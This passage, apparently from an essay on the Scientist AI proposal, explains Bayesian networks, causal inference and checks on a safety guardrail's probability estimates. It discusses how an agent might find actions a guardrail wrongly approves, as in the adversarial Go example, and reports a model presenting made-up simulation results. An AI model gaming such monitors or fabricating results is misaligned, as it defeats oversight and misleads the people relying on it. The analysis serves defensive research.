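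The design of the network still matters at a given size. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compares ordinary image networks with attribute-invariant networks, in which a built-in assumption about image attributes affects how training adjusts the weights. Across five datasets, the attribute-invariant networks had 23.43% higher average accuracy on held-out combinations. Redhardt and colleagues similarly found that Transformers needed fewer tasks than simpler networks. Scale can make up for a lack of built-in structure, but this requires more data.

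How far this applies to large language models is less clear. Redhardt and colleagues note that, in many earlier studies, large models did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and the gap did not close as the models grew. They used artificial tasks because controlling what training covers requires knowing how the data are generated, which nobody knows for real text. When a language model answers a difficult question correctly, its score alone does not show whether it recombined what it knew or its training text contained something very similar.

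One partial remedy is to examine a network's internal activity. Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover a task's modules from that activity. When the decoder succeeded, the network usually handled new combinations well. Four image generators showed a weaker version of this pattern on prompts such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. Developers can therefore measure the decoder's success in addition to the network's accuracy on the combinations they thought to test, though the correlation does not prove that a particular answer is right.

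### What Scientist AI assumes about language

In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu describe an inference network that builds each answer in a series of small steps. They argue that after training on diverse questions, the network can "mix and match" steps it has seen to reach new answers, much as a chemist makes new molecules from familiar groups of atoms. They also see the combinatorially large number of possible training questions as an advantage, because a network with an unlimited supply of fresh questions is unlikely to overfit.

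The formal case for Scientist AI relies on compositionality in one of its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will have *semantic coverage* of the statements of interest (Assumption 4.11). This means the Predictor does not confidently rule out a statement's intended meaning unless the data logically justify doing so. If a statement is ambiguous, the ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer.

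They give two main reasons to expect this. First, existing language models handle meaning well, and a Predictor that closely approximates its target should inherit that ability. Second, each statement is tied to many others. "Compound C is toxic" has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with measurements of the compound, with people's claims about it, and with whatever it implies or contradicts. A Predictor that gave the sentence some other meaning would explain this evidence less well. The compositionality of language then extends these meanings to new statements, they write, "insofar as these anchoring constraints are learned and respected."

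Bengio and colleagues describe this claim as a modelling and engineering premise with informal support, and their later claim that the Predictor is accurate depends on it. They recommend testing it in any real implementation, for example by checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether they respect contradiction and entailment. They also suggest testing kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as things people had said rather than as facts.

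Such tests could refute the premise. Passing them would be evidence that the Predictor interprets new sentences correctly, but weaker evidence that its probabilities are right, since it can give the same wrong probability to a sentence and all of its paraphrases.

Language is also compositional in a way that probability is not. If somebody knows whether it rained and whether the sprinkler ran, the meaning of "and" settles whether "it rained and the sprinkler ran" is true. But the probabilities of the two parts do not settle the probability of the whole. In the garden, the probability of rain is 0.2 and the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.42, so given only those two numbers, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.2. It is 0.02, because the gardener seldom runs the sprinkler on rainy nights. A Predictor could interpret the sentence correctly and still need to learn how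 often the gardener does this.

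## Computing answers from a structured world model

A program that stores the probability of rain and how often the gardener runs the sprinkler on rainy nights can compute the probability of "it rained and the sprinkler ran", even if no one has asked for it before. The second reply to the coverage argument uses the same idea. The world may have few mechanisms even though people can ask a vast number of questions about it, so a system could learn the mechanisms and calculate the answers.

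### From mechanisms to answers

A *Bayesian network* consists of a diagram with arrows between variables and a small table for each variable. In the causal version, the arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*, and its table gives the probability of "yes" for each combination of the parents' values.

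A variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k numbers, so a network of n variables with at most k parents each needs at most n·2^k. For 100 variables with up to three parents each, that is 800 numbers, compared with 1.3 × 10^30 for the joint table.

Suppose the garden has a fourth variable, whether there are muddy shoes by the door in the morning. Muddy shoes appear after 80% of nights that leave the grass wet and 10% of nights that leave it dry. Multiplying one entry from each small table gives any row of the joint table:

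P(rain, sprinkler, grass, shoes) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(grass | rain, sprinkler) × P(shoes | grass)

The four tables hold 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 9 numbers, while the joint table needs 15. The nine numbers determine every row of the joint table, and therefore the answer to every observational query.

They determine the interventional answers too. An intervention replaces the mechanism of the variable that someone sets and leaves the other mechanisms alone. To compute its effect, delete that variable's factor from the product and use the set value everywhere else. This rule is the *truncated factorization*. If the neighbour shuts the valve, it gives

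P(rain, grass, shoes | do(sprinkler = off)) = P(rain) × P(grass | rain, off) × P(shoes | grass)

Now suppose that the neighbour has shut the valve and there are muddy shoes by the door. How probable is it that it rained? With the sprinkler off, the grass is wet after 90% of rainy nights and 5% of dry ones, so

rain and muddy shoes: 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.146

no rain and muddy shoes: 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.108

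and the answer is 0.146 / 0.254, or about 0.57. If the gardener had left the sprinkler off instead, the deleted factor would stay in the product (0.9 for rainy nights and 0.5 for dry ones), and the answer would be 0.71. If somebody had soaked the lawn with a hose, the factor for the grass would drop out, and the probability of rain would be 0.2 with or without muddy shoes.

With four variables, there are 4 × 5³ = 500 questions about one variable given observed or set values of the others, and the nine numbers are enough to compute every answer. With 100 variables, 800 numbers are enough for 1.6 × 10^71 questions. Bengio and Hu describe a causal model as "an exponentially large family of distributions indexed by a choice of intervention". If each of 100 variables can be left alone, set to "yes" or set to "no", the family has 5.2 × 10^47 members.

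The 800 numbers still have to be estimated from data. Estimating one of them to within about a percentage point (one standard error) takes up to 2,500 cases with the right combination of parent values. If that combination occurs once in 1,000 cases, finding 2,500 of them takes about 2.5 million cases in total. The data therefore still has to cover 800 local situations, but not all 10^71 questions.

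### The cost of calculating

A compact model can still have answers that nobody can compute in a reasonable time. For example, a network could represent 100 coins and 400 conditions such as "coin 3 is heads, or coin 17 is tails, or coin 58 is heads". Each condition is a variable with three coins as parents. Another 399 variables, with two parents each, combine the conditions to show whether all of them hold. This network needs only 4,896 numbers.

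The probability that all 400 conditions hold is above zero exactly when some arrangement of the coins satisfies them all. No known method can quickly determine in every case whether such an arrangement exists. Cooper (1990), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, used a similar construction to prove that exact inference is *NP-hard*, so a method that was always fast would also solve a huge family of other problems believed to be intractable. Multiplying the probability by 2^100 gives the number of arrangements that satisfy all the conditions, and Roth (1996), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that exact inference is as hard as counting problems of this kind.

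Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty. If a fast method could always estimate a conditional probability to within 0.49, it could also be used to find a solution. The first step would be to estimate the probability that the first coin is heads, given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has heads. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below one, so some solution has tails. Fixing the first coin accordingly and repeating the step for the others would find a solution, if one exists, with at most 100 estimates. Dagum and Luby (1993) used this argument to prove that even such a loose approximation is NP-hard. As with the simulated nights in the garden, the difficulty comes from conditioning on something rare.

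These results concern the worst case, and inference is easy in many networks. The usual measure of difficulty is *treewidth*, which is defined on an undirected graph that links each variable to its parents and links parents that share a child. An elimination procedure removes the variables from this graph one at a time, each time linking all the remaining neighbours of the removed variable to each other. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, minimised over all possible orders of removal.

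Removing a variable corresponds to summing over it. If it has w neighbours, the result is a table with 2^w entries, so a calculation with treewidth w takes roughly n·2^(w+1) steps. In the river example, if the days are removed in order, each has at most one neighbour when it is removed, so the treewidth is 1 and any query takes a few hundred steps. A square field of 100 × 100 plots, where the state of each plot depends on the plots to its north and west, can be described by at most 40,000 numbers, but its treewidth is about 100, so this method would take over 10^34 steps. Interventions never raise the treewidth, because they only delete arrows.

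One way to avoid hard calculations is to use only models that make them easy. A *probabilistic circuit* builds a joint distribution from single-variable distributions by repeatedly multiplying parts and taking weighted averages of them. It may multiply only parts that involve different variables and average only parts that involve the same variables. These restrictions make it possible to sum over a variable that a query leaves out by replacing each of that variable's distributions with 1. One pass through the circuit then gives the exact probability of any partial set of values, and two passes give any conditional probability. In a circuit with a million connections, a conditional probability therefore takes about two million steps.

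However, the circuit may have to be enormous. If every compact Bayesian network had a compact circuit that was easy to find, the coin problem would be easy too. So if such problems are as hard as experts believe, some compact networks have only huge circuits or circuits that nobody can find quickly. A circuit for the joint table is also not enough to answer interventional queries, because the table doesn't determine their answers.

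### Separating knowledge from inference

A few rules can thus define answers that take a vast amount of calculation, which is why Bengio and Hu argue for separating the world model from the inference machine. They want a compact world model, because it must be learned from limited data and a large network can easily overfit, and a large inference machine, because a larger network better approximates the long calculations. They consider it a weakness of current language models that one network does both jobs, because it may fit its training data with an implicit world model that is more complicated than necessary.

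In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the imbalance with the game of Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but perfect play is infeasible to compute, and strong play takes a large neural network. Because AlphaGo had the rules, it could generate as many practice games as its computers allowed, and it surpassed the human experts whose games it might otherwise have imitated. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but predicting a molecule's properties from them takes simulations that need a lot of computing power.

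So they expect to need real data mainly to identify the theories, which can then generate practice questions, even about dangerous situations that are rare in the data. They acknowledge that this approach has worked best in games and simulations, where somebody supplied the rules, and has generally been less successful where a system had to learn the rules itself.

Separating the world model from the inference machine helps because it gives every practice question a well-defined answer and makes new questions easy to generate. But the coverage problem remains, because the inference machine still has to generalize from the practice questions to all the others.

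Go also provides an example of this failing. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program that normally plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, although it was not good at Go in general. It won by steering KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's world model was not at fault, because it contained the exact rules of Go. KataGo had also trained on an enormous number of games against itself. An agent searching for actions that a guardrail will wrongly approve is doing much the same thing as this opponent.

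A structured model offers a way to find such errors, because a suspicious answer can be checked with a slower calculation from the same mechanisms. Jeewajee and Kaelbling's results on images also suggest that calculating from a model helps with unfamiliar questions.

### What observations and experiments can settle

The calculations so far used a diagram whose arrows were given. When a system has to learn the arrows from observations, the same table may fit an arrow in either direction, as in the garden example.

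This ambiguity is the normal case. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*. It concerns three levels of question: what we would observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. For almost every causal model, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. ("Almost every" has a technical meaning here, that the exceptions form a set of measure zero.)

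A network could therefore train on every observational query, answer all of them perfectly, and still have no basis for answering many interventional queries. To answer those, it needs experiments or assumptions about the causal structure.

Experimenters who can randomize many variables at once need surprisingly few experiments to find all the arrows. For example, 100 variables can each have a different seven-digit binary label, since there are 128 such labels. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose label has a 1 in the first place, the second does the same for the second place, and so on through the seventh. Any two labels differ in at least one place, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomizes one of them and not the other.

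Passive observation shows which pairs of variables are directly linked. The experiments show the direction of each link, because a randomized variable still influences its effects but no longer responds to its causes. Seven experiments plus the passive data are therefore enough for 100 variables. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) prove that the number of experiments needed in the worst case is close to the logarithm of the number of variables. If each experiment can randomize only one variable, 100 variables may require 99 experiments.

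By the same method, 17 experiments would be enough for 100,000 variables, but each would set about half of the variables at random, which is impossible for most facts about the world. The result also assumes no feedback loops, no hidden common causes, and enough data to reveal every dependence. Real interventions are often imprecise too. For instance, a drug may affect several genes, and nobody may know which. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) gives an example of two different combinations of a causal graph and an intervention that can't be distinguished from data alone.

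### Predicting combinations of interventions

A guardrail often has to judge several changes at once, but experiments may have tested each one only separately. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, prove that such experiments are not enough, in general, to determine the combined effect. Their example uses abstract yes-or-no variables, but it can be adapted to describe a cooling system.

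The system has a pump that runs whenever the power is on. A valve opens if the pump is running, the power is on and a sensor triggers. Two theories explain when cooling water flows. According to the pump theory, water flows if the pump is running, the valve is open, the power is on and the filter is clear. According to the booster theory, a booster on the same power supply moves the water instead of the pump, so only the valve, the power and the filter matter. The engineers can record the pump, the valve and the water, but not the power, the sensor or the filter.

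In normal operation, the valve opens only when the pump is running, so the theories agree. If someone turns the pump off, the valve stays closed and no water flows under either theory. If someone forces the valve open, the pump still runs exactly when the power is on, so the theories still agree. They disagree only if someone turns the pump off and forces the valve open. In that case, the probability of water is zero under the pump theory and p² under the booster theory, assuming the power is on and the filter is clear independently, each with probability p. No amount of data from normal operation or from changing one thing at a time can show which theory is right.

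Kekić and colleagues then give two conditions under which single interventions are enough. First, the outcome must be a sum of contributions, one for each action, though each contribution can be a complicated function of its action and a hidden cause linked to that action. Second, the actions must cover the same range of values in every experiment. Passive data plus ten kinds of experiment can then replace up to 1,024 combinations of ten on-off actions. In simulations, their method performed about as well as models trained directly on joint interventions. The cooling system violates the first condition because its causes are combined by "and" rather than added.

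Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, allow some interactions. They assume that the probability of an outcome is proportional to a product of factors, each of which depends on only a few of the interventions. In their example there are three on-off interventions. One factor depends on the first two, and another depends on the last two. Writing 110 for an experiment with only the first two switched on, the factors cancel in such a way that, for a yes-or-no outcome,

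odds(111) = odds(110) × odds(011) / odds(010)

Suppose the first of three interventions multiplies the odds of an outcome by the same factor whether or not the third is applied. If the odds are 1 to 4 with only the second intervention and 1 to 1 with the first two, that factor is 4. If the odds are 1 to 2 with the last two, they are therefore 2 to 1 with all three, even if nobody has tried that combination. Under this assumption, the results of six of the eight possible experiments determine the other two.

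Suppose 100 interventions are arranged in a line and each factor depends on two neighbouring interventions. Then 200 experiments are enough to determine the results of all 1.3 × 10^30 combinations. One experiment has no interventions, 100 have a single intervention and 99 have a neighbouring pair. This works even with hidden causes or feedback loops, provided the factors are correct.

But someone has to know which interventions share a factor. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues say this knowledge may come from experts or from data. Learning it from data requires assuming that independences seen in past experiments also hold in untested ones. The researchers also warn that the factors may be too broad to determine any new result. They see no clear reason to expect a flexible model to predict the effects of pairs of interventions if past experiments never switched on two together.

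### A test on genes

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested predictions about pairs of genes left out of training. They used measurements from cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained several deep-learning models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had the models predict how the other pairs would change the activity of thousands of genes.

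A simple baseline adds the effects of the two single genes on a logarithmic scale and uses no data on pairs. Every deep model had larger errors than this baseline. None of the deep models predicted interactions, where the effect of a pair differs from the sum, better than a second baseline that assumed the cells did not change.

Other researchers have replied that the usual error measures are misleading. Most genes barely respond to any given change, so a model can score well by predicting an average response and ignoring which genes were changed. Miller and colleagues (2025) report that deep models beat uninformative baselines on measures that better detect real differences. This reply seems stronger for predictions about new single genes than for pairs, because the additive prediction for a pair is informative in that it uses the measured effects of both genes. Another possible reply is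 that the models learned from only 62 of the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 genes.

The result supports building structure into a model when data are scarce, since a fixed rule did better than networks that had to learn one. But the additive rule is still inadequate for safety purposes, because a sum of single effects can never predict an interaction.

### When the structure is wrong

Scientist AI relies on mechanisms to connect past data with new situations. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define a causal model as a program, because there are far too many variables to list. The program takes any variable and returns its parents and its mechanism. They require every future variable to share a mechanism with some past variable. For example, tomorrow's rain wets the grass the same way last year's rain did, so data about last year reduce uncertainty about tomorrow. The training questions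 can include interventions drawn from pieces of these causal models.

The paper also assumes that at least one correct causal model is among the candidates, and that enough data makes it possible to learn as much about the causal structure as observation allows. Bengio and colleagues defend the first assumption by pointing out that the candidates include computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. But a correct theory among them can still have very little weight.

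In the cooling system, for example, suppose p is 0.99 and an AI agent proposes to turn off the pump and hold the valve open. The harm would be a loss of cooling water, which has a probability of 1 under the pump theory and about 0.02 under the booster theory. If both theories have equal weight, the probability of harm is 0.51, and any sensible guardrail would block the action. But the booster theory has one fewer condition. If that makes it ten bits shorter, Scientist AI's prior gives it 1,024 times as much weight, and the probability of harm falls to about 0.021. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would then allow the action.

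If the pump theory is true, the plant then loses its cooling. In this case the Predictor would have matched the posterior perfectly, so better coverage of the queries would not have helped. Shared mechanisms might help, because data from other plants could show that pumps usually move water. How much they help depends on whether the system treats this pump as the same kind as those.

A theory can also get too little weight because the system never finds it. There are 25 possible causal graphs for three variables and about 4 × 10^18 for ten, so the search for structure is also a combinatorial problem. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare it to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where to look, but nothing guarantees finding every peak. They suggest starting the search with all existing scientific theories. They note that methods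 for learning a posterior over causal models have so far dealt only with short theories in particular fields.

The two parts of the design are not fully independent. Weighing a theory against the data can be intractable, so the inference machine may have to approximate the calculation. According to the 2025 proposal, the approximation tends to give too little weight to theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. Bengio and colleagues see this as a benefit because it explains why people use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. But the approximation also means that errors in the inference machine can affect which theories it learns from.

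Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a neural network cannot provide the assurance that a world model is supposed to give. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests gives us little reason to trust its other answers, whereas we trust a pocket calculator because a simple theory of how it works covers every pair of numbers. He concludes that engineers should build world models with symbolic methods or conventional software. The comparison understates how well random tests can measure average accuracy, but it is more persuasive about rare errors.

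Worden also points out that AI systems can do harm through their effects on people, so a world model has to include social life. He notes that the 2025 proposal does not explicitly define the scope of its world model, though he believes Bengio intends to include the social world. Including it could require more than the 800 numbers counted earlier, because that count assumed at most three parents per variable. If a person's decision depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, a full table for it needs 2^20 numbers, or about a million. If each fact adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as in the insurer's first rule, 21 numbers are enough. The structured approach therefore still depends on regularities within each mechanism.

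A structural error in a world model is easier to locate and repair than thousands of separate wrong answers. An engineer who reads the booster theory can see that it has no arrow from the pump to the water, and can safely test whether the flow depends on the pump by turning the pump off and forcing the valve open on a spare system. If no water flows in repeated trials, adding the arrow corrects every answer that depended on its absence, at least when the program calculates answers directly. An inference machine trained on the old theory would need more training.

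## Checking an answer when the question arrives

Training has to prepare a network for every possible question, but its users need correct answers only to the questions they ask. A guardrail that judges a million proposals needs a million correct answers, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. It can also use far more computation per answer, since the computation for 10^15 training queries, divided among a million proposals, would allow a billion extra queries about each one. The third reply to the coverage argument is that a system should use some of this computation to check each answer before anyone relies on it.

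A check is useful only if wrong answers usually fail it. This is hard to achieve when the same network produces both the answer and the numbers it is checked against.

### Answers that ought to agree

The cheapest checks use the rules of probability. For any two statements a and b,

P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b)

because each side is the probability that both statements are true. Suppose a network returns 0.02 for rain given wet grass in the garden example. A program can ask it for three more probabilities: rain, wet grass, and wet grass given rain. If the network returns the correct values for these, the left side is 0.2 × 0.905 = 0.181 and the right side is 0.561 × 0.02 = 0.011. At least one of the four answers must be wrong, and the program has found this out without knowing any correct answer. It can't tell which one is wrong, because the two sides would also match if wet grass given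 rain had a probability of 0.056.

Such a check is good at catching isolated errors, because correct answers to related questions will contradict a single wrong answer. But questions related to a long question are usually long too, and nearly all of them will also be missing from the training data.

A network's design can rule out some conflicts in advance. Chang and colleagues' network predicts each target separately from the evidence, so adding a target to a query never changes the answers about the others. This design does not enforce the equation above, because the equation's terms have different evidence.

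Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks of this kind to language models that forecast real events. They scored each conflict by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. If a model gives an event probability p and its negation probability r, the score is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

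Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. The extra weight near 0 and 1 suits a guardrail, where the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of harm is crucial. By this measure, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 18% to 66% of cases, depending on the rule and the set of questions.

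Models with fewer conflicts tended to forecast better, but this depended on the rule. For the rule P(a) × P(b | a) = P(a and b), the correlation between a model's conflicts and its forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Uninformative forecasts can satisfy some rules. A model that always answers 50% passes the negation rule but fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

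These correlations compare whole models, whereas a query-time check has to separate good answers from bad ones within a single model. *Latent Coherence* tests this on seven models from 2026. In one item, the model reads what three news sources have reported about a textile plant, along with how often two of them were right in the past. In separate calls, it then estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources, the Gazette, is careful, and the probability of closure if the Gazette is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers fit together:

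0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The best models came close to this consistency. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the totals implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap exceeded 0.5 in log-odds, or about 12 percentage points near 50%, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was below 0.1.

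Part of this is arithmetic. If two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one of them must be off by at least half the difference, so a large gap proves that there is an error. A small gap proves nothing. Even when the gap was below 0.1, the average error was between 0.21 and 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. (Some of it came from items that described probabilities with words such as "usually".)

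In the same study, a check also caught an answer that confused seeing with doing. Asked how likely a battery is to keep its capacity if someone imposes slow charging on it, DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.67, but its own answers about the two production lines implied the correct value, 0.605. The 0.67 was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, and most of those came from one line.

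How a program asks for the related answers also affects how many conflicts it finds. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for conflicts in three language models' forecasts. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, over half of the scenarios contained a conflict for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in one conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit, so agreement within a conversation is weaker evidence that the answers are right. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem in Scientist AI by requiring its Predictor to keep no memory between queries.

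### Coherent and wrong

Now consider a network that answers every question about the garden from a single joint table, but a table in which it rains on only one night in 100. Everything else about the garden is right. This network gives rain a probability of 0.01, wet grass given rain 0.905, wet grass 0.479, and rain given wet grass 0.019. Both sides of the equation are then

0.01 × 0.905 = 0.479 × 0.019 = 0.009

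All its other answers are also consistent with one another, because they come from one table. It will therefore pass any coherence check, even though it returns 0.019 where the correct answer is 0.32.

Coherence checks catch a network that gives contradictory answers about a danger, but not one whose answers are consistent with each other and all omit the danger.

Making answers agree does not necessarily make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions, then replaces the model's answers with the consistent set that would win the most in bets against the originals. The new answers broke the rules used to adjust them less often, but they did not reliably do better on other rules or produce better forecasts. Training a network to pass such checks also makes passing them weaker evidence of accuracy.

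### Weighting the network's guesses

A stronger check compares the network with a separate model that can compute the joint probability of any complete explanation and the evidence, as the garden's joint table can. This computation is usually easy even when finding the posterior is hard, because it multiplies the numbers for one scenario instead of summing over all scenarios.

The method is *importance sampling*. The network proposes explanations at random, and each one gets a weight equal to its joint probability under the model divided by the probability with which the network proposes it. Explanations that the network proposes too rarely get large weights, and those it proposes too often get small ones. Suppose the grass is wet and the network nearly always blames the sprinkler:

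| Explanation | Joint probability | Network's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, sprinkler on | 0.019 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| Rain, sprinkler off | 0.162 | 0.02 | 8.1 |
| No rain, sprinkler on | 0.360 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| No rain, sprinkler off | 0.020 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The network's own answer for rain is 0.03. In 1,000 draws, the four explanations should come up about 10, 20, 950 and 20 times. The weights then add up to 561, of which the rainy explanations contribute 181, so weighting corrects the answer to 181 / 561, or 0.32.

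They also show how much correcting it needed. The *effective sample size* is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If the network matched the posterior, every weight would be 0.561 and the effective sample size would be 1,000. Here it is about 209, so the 1,000 draws are roughly as informative as 209 draws from the true posterior. A program could treat a low effective sample size as a warning and switch to a slower method.

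Ko and Domke use this method with their inference network, which takes the prior and the likelihoods as part of its input, so the joint probability is always available. They report that with reweighting, the network's answers matched those of much longer runs of standard methods with a fraction of the computation.

The effective sample size tends to shrink as the number of unknown quantities grows. If a small mismatch in one quantity leaves 90% of the draws effective, and the mismatches are independent, then 16 quantities leave 0.9^16, or about 19%, and 64 leave about 0.1%. With 64 quantities, 1,000 draws therefore have an effective sample size of about one. This may be why reweighting did not always help Ko and Domke's network on problems with more unknown quantities than it had been trained on.

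### When all the weights are equal

A collapse in the effective sample size is visible, but the more serious failure can't be detected from the weights. Suppose a factory alarm has two possible explanations, a broken sensor and a stuck valve. Each has a joint probability of 0.01 with the alarm, so each has a posterior probability of one half. The network has learned only about the sensor and proposes it every time, so every weight is 0.01 / 1 = 0.01. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 1,000 out of 1,000, the best possible score. The check passes even though the network gives the stuck valve a probability of zero instead of one half.

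Giving every explanation some chance of being proposed does not solve this. If the network proposes the valve once in a million draws, 1,000 draws will miss it 99.9% of the time. In the rare run that includes it, its weight is 10,000, and the effective sample size drops to about 1. The check would work with enough draws, but nothing in a typical run indicates that more are needed. Full support in training has the same problem.

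Two methods reduce the danger. The first is to compare the average weight, which estimates the probability of the evidence, with real records. The average weight here is 0.01, so if factory records show that the alarm goes off on 2% of days, half of the probability is missing. No such record exists for a long and unusual question. The second method is to take some draws from a simulation that ignores the alarm. In this example a stuck valve has a prior probability of at least 0.01, so 1,000 of those draws would include about ten or more stuck valves. This works only when the missing explanation is fairly common to begin with.

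Training also affects whether a network covers every explanation. Ko and Domke simulate problems and train their network to give high probability to the values that produced each simulated dataset. A network that ignored stuck valves would incur a large loss whenever a simulated alarm came from one, so training pushes it to include them. Their network returns a single bell curve, so when the correct distribution has two separate peaks, the best it can do is a wide curve that covers both. For two equal peaks ten standard deviations apart, that curve has an effective sample size of about 34%, so the poor fit is visible in the weights. Because this protection comes from training, it is weakest for the kinds of question that training rarely included.

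The method also depends on the joint probabilities. If they come from a wrong theory, such as the booster theory of the cooling pump, the weights pull the answer towards that theory's posterior. If the network being checked supplies them, reweighting is only another test of whether its answers agree with each other.

### Asking for the intermediate steps

Scientist AI has a slower way of answering, which Bengio and colleagues compare to deliberate reasoning rather than quick intuition. A second trained component, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that could help explain the query. The Predictor estimates each statement's probability, and the system draws truth values according to those estimates. The Predictor then answers the original query as if the drawn values were known. The system repeats this with new draws, and possibly new statements, and averages the answers.

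For the query "rain, given wet grass", the Explainer might propose "the sprinkler ran". With accurate estimates from the Predictor, the average approaches

0.676 × 0.050 + 0.324 × 0.890 = 0.32

where 0.676 is the probability that the sprinkler ran given wet grass, and 0.050 and 0.890 are the probabilities of rain with the sprinkler on and off. If the direct answer is 0.02, the longer route improves it, and the disagreement is a warning. The longer route helps most when the small questions are more familiar than the original one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch may justify more confidence than a direct guess.

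But the Predictor supplies every number in the calculation, so the two routes can share errors. If it estimates the probability that the sprinkler ran at 0.98 instead of 0.676, the average falls to 0.067. The Explainer may also propose something irrelevant, such as "a dog barked in the night". If the Predictor gives 0.02 whether or not the dog barked, the average is also 0.02, and the agreement between the two routes is no evidence that 0.02 is correct. Omitting a relevant statement can be the most harmful error. In the earlier example of an agent that wants to delete a duplicate folder, the action looks safe unless somebody raises the possibility that the original is gone.

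Random draws can also miss rare but important statements. If a statement has a one in 1,000 chance of being true but would make harm certain, 100 draws will miss it about 90% of the time. When there are few statements, a program can avoid this by calculating the exact average over all combinations, but each added statement doubles the number of combinations.

Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth". They make it harder for the Explainer to leave out what matters. For example, when a query involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the question of whether the claim is true. They also argue that a plausible chain of reasoning would violate the consistency rules enforced in training if it didn't support its conclusion. Training therefore makes such chains less likely, but it penalizes them only on the queries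 it samples.

Current language models, which had no such training, gain little from breaking a question up. In *Latent Coherence*, the total built from a model's intermediate answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the two were far apart, the total was closer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. The two most consistent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while the model that reasoned longest used about 16,900 and ranked third in consistency.

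Extra computation helped much more when some of it ran outside the network. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and asked models to work out which class a sample belonged to from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave every probability distribution the models needed. Without reasoning, the models' answers were far from the correct posterior even when a formula existed for it; reasoning made them nearly exact in those cases. In a harder version with no such formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

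The code helped because the simulation's output didn't depend on the probability the network assigned to it. But the prompt described each world completely, so the model only had to translate that description into a program. A guardrail would need a good world model before it could do the same.

### Questions unlike those in training

A system can also withhold an answer when a question is too unfamiliar. To do this, it needs a measure of how far the question is from familiar ones. Nearly all long questions are absent from the training data, so a system that abstained on every new question would almost never answer a long one.

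Counting the differences between questions doesn't work well as a measure of distance. Suppose each question gives the values of 100 yes-or-no variables, and training draws 10^15 of these lists at random. The closest training example to a new list will usually differ from it in 12 or 13 places, so hardly any question has a near neighbour. Even a near neighbour may not help. In the lamp example, flipping a single relevant switch reverses the answer. In the river example, dozens of readings can change without affecting the answer, as long as the nearest readings on each side stay the same. A good measure of distance has to ignore the differences that don't affect the answer, and identifying them is much of what the network was supposed to learn.

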